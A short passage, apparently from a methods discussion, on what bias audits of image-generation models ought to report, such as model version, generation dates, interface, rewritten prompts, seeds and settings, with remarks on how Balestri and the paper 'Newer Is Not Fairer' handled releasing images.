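The report should also identify the exact model version, not just the product name, and the dates when the auditor made the images. It should name the interface and the type of request (Balestri names only the service, Azure). If the interface returns rewritten prompts, the auditor should save them with the images. Otherwise, the report should state that the prompts may have been rewritten without the auditor's knowledge.

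For open-weight models, other researchers also need the seeds, the image size, the number of steps and any list of things to avoid. Balestri published the images, which is worth doing where possible. *Newer Is Not Fairer* released its code and settings but withheld the images to prevent misuse, so anyone checking its figures for nurses would have to generate the images again.
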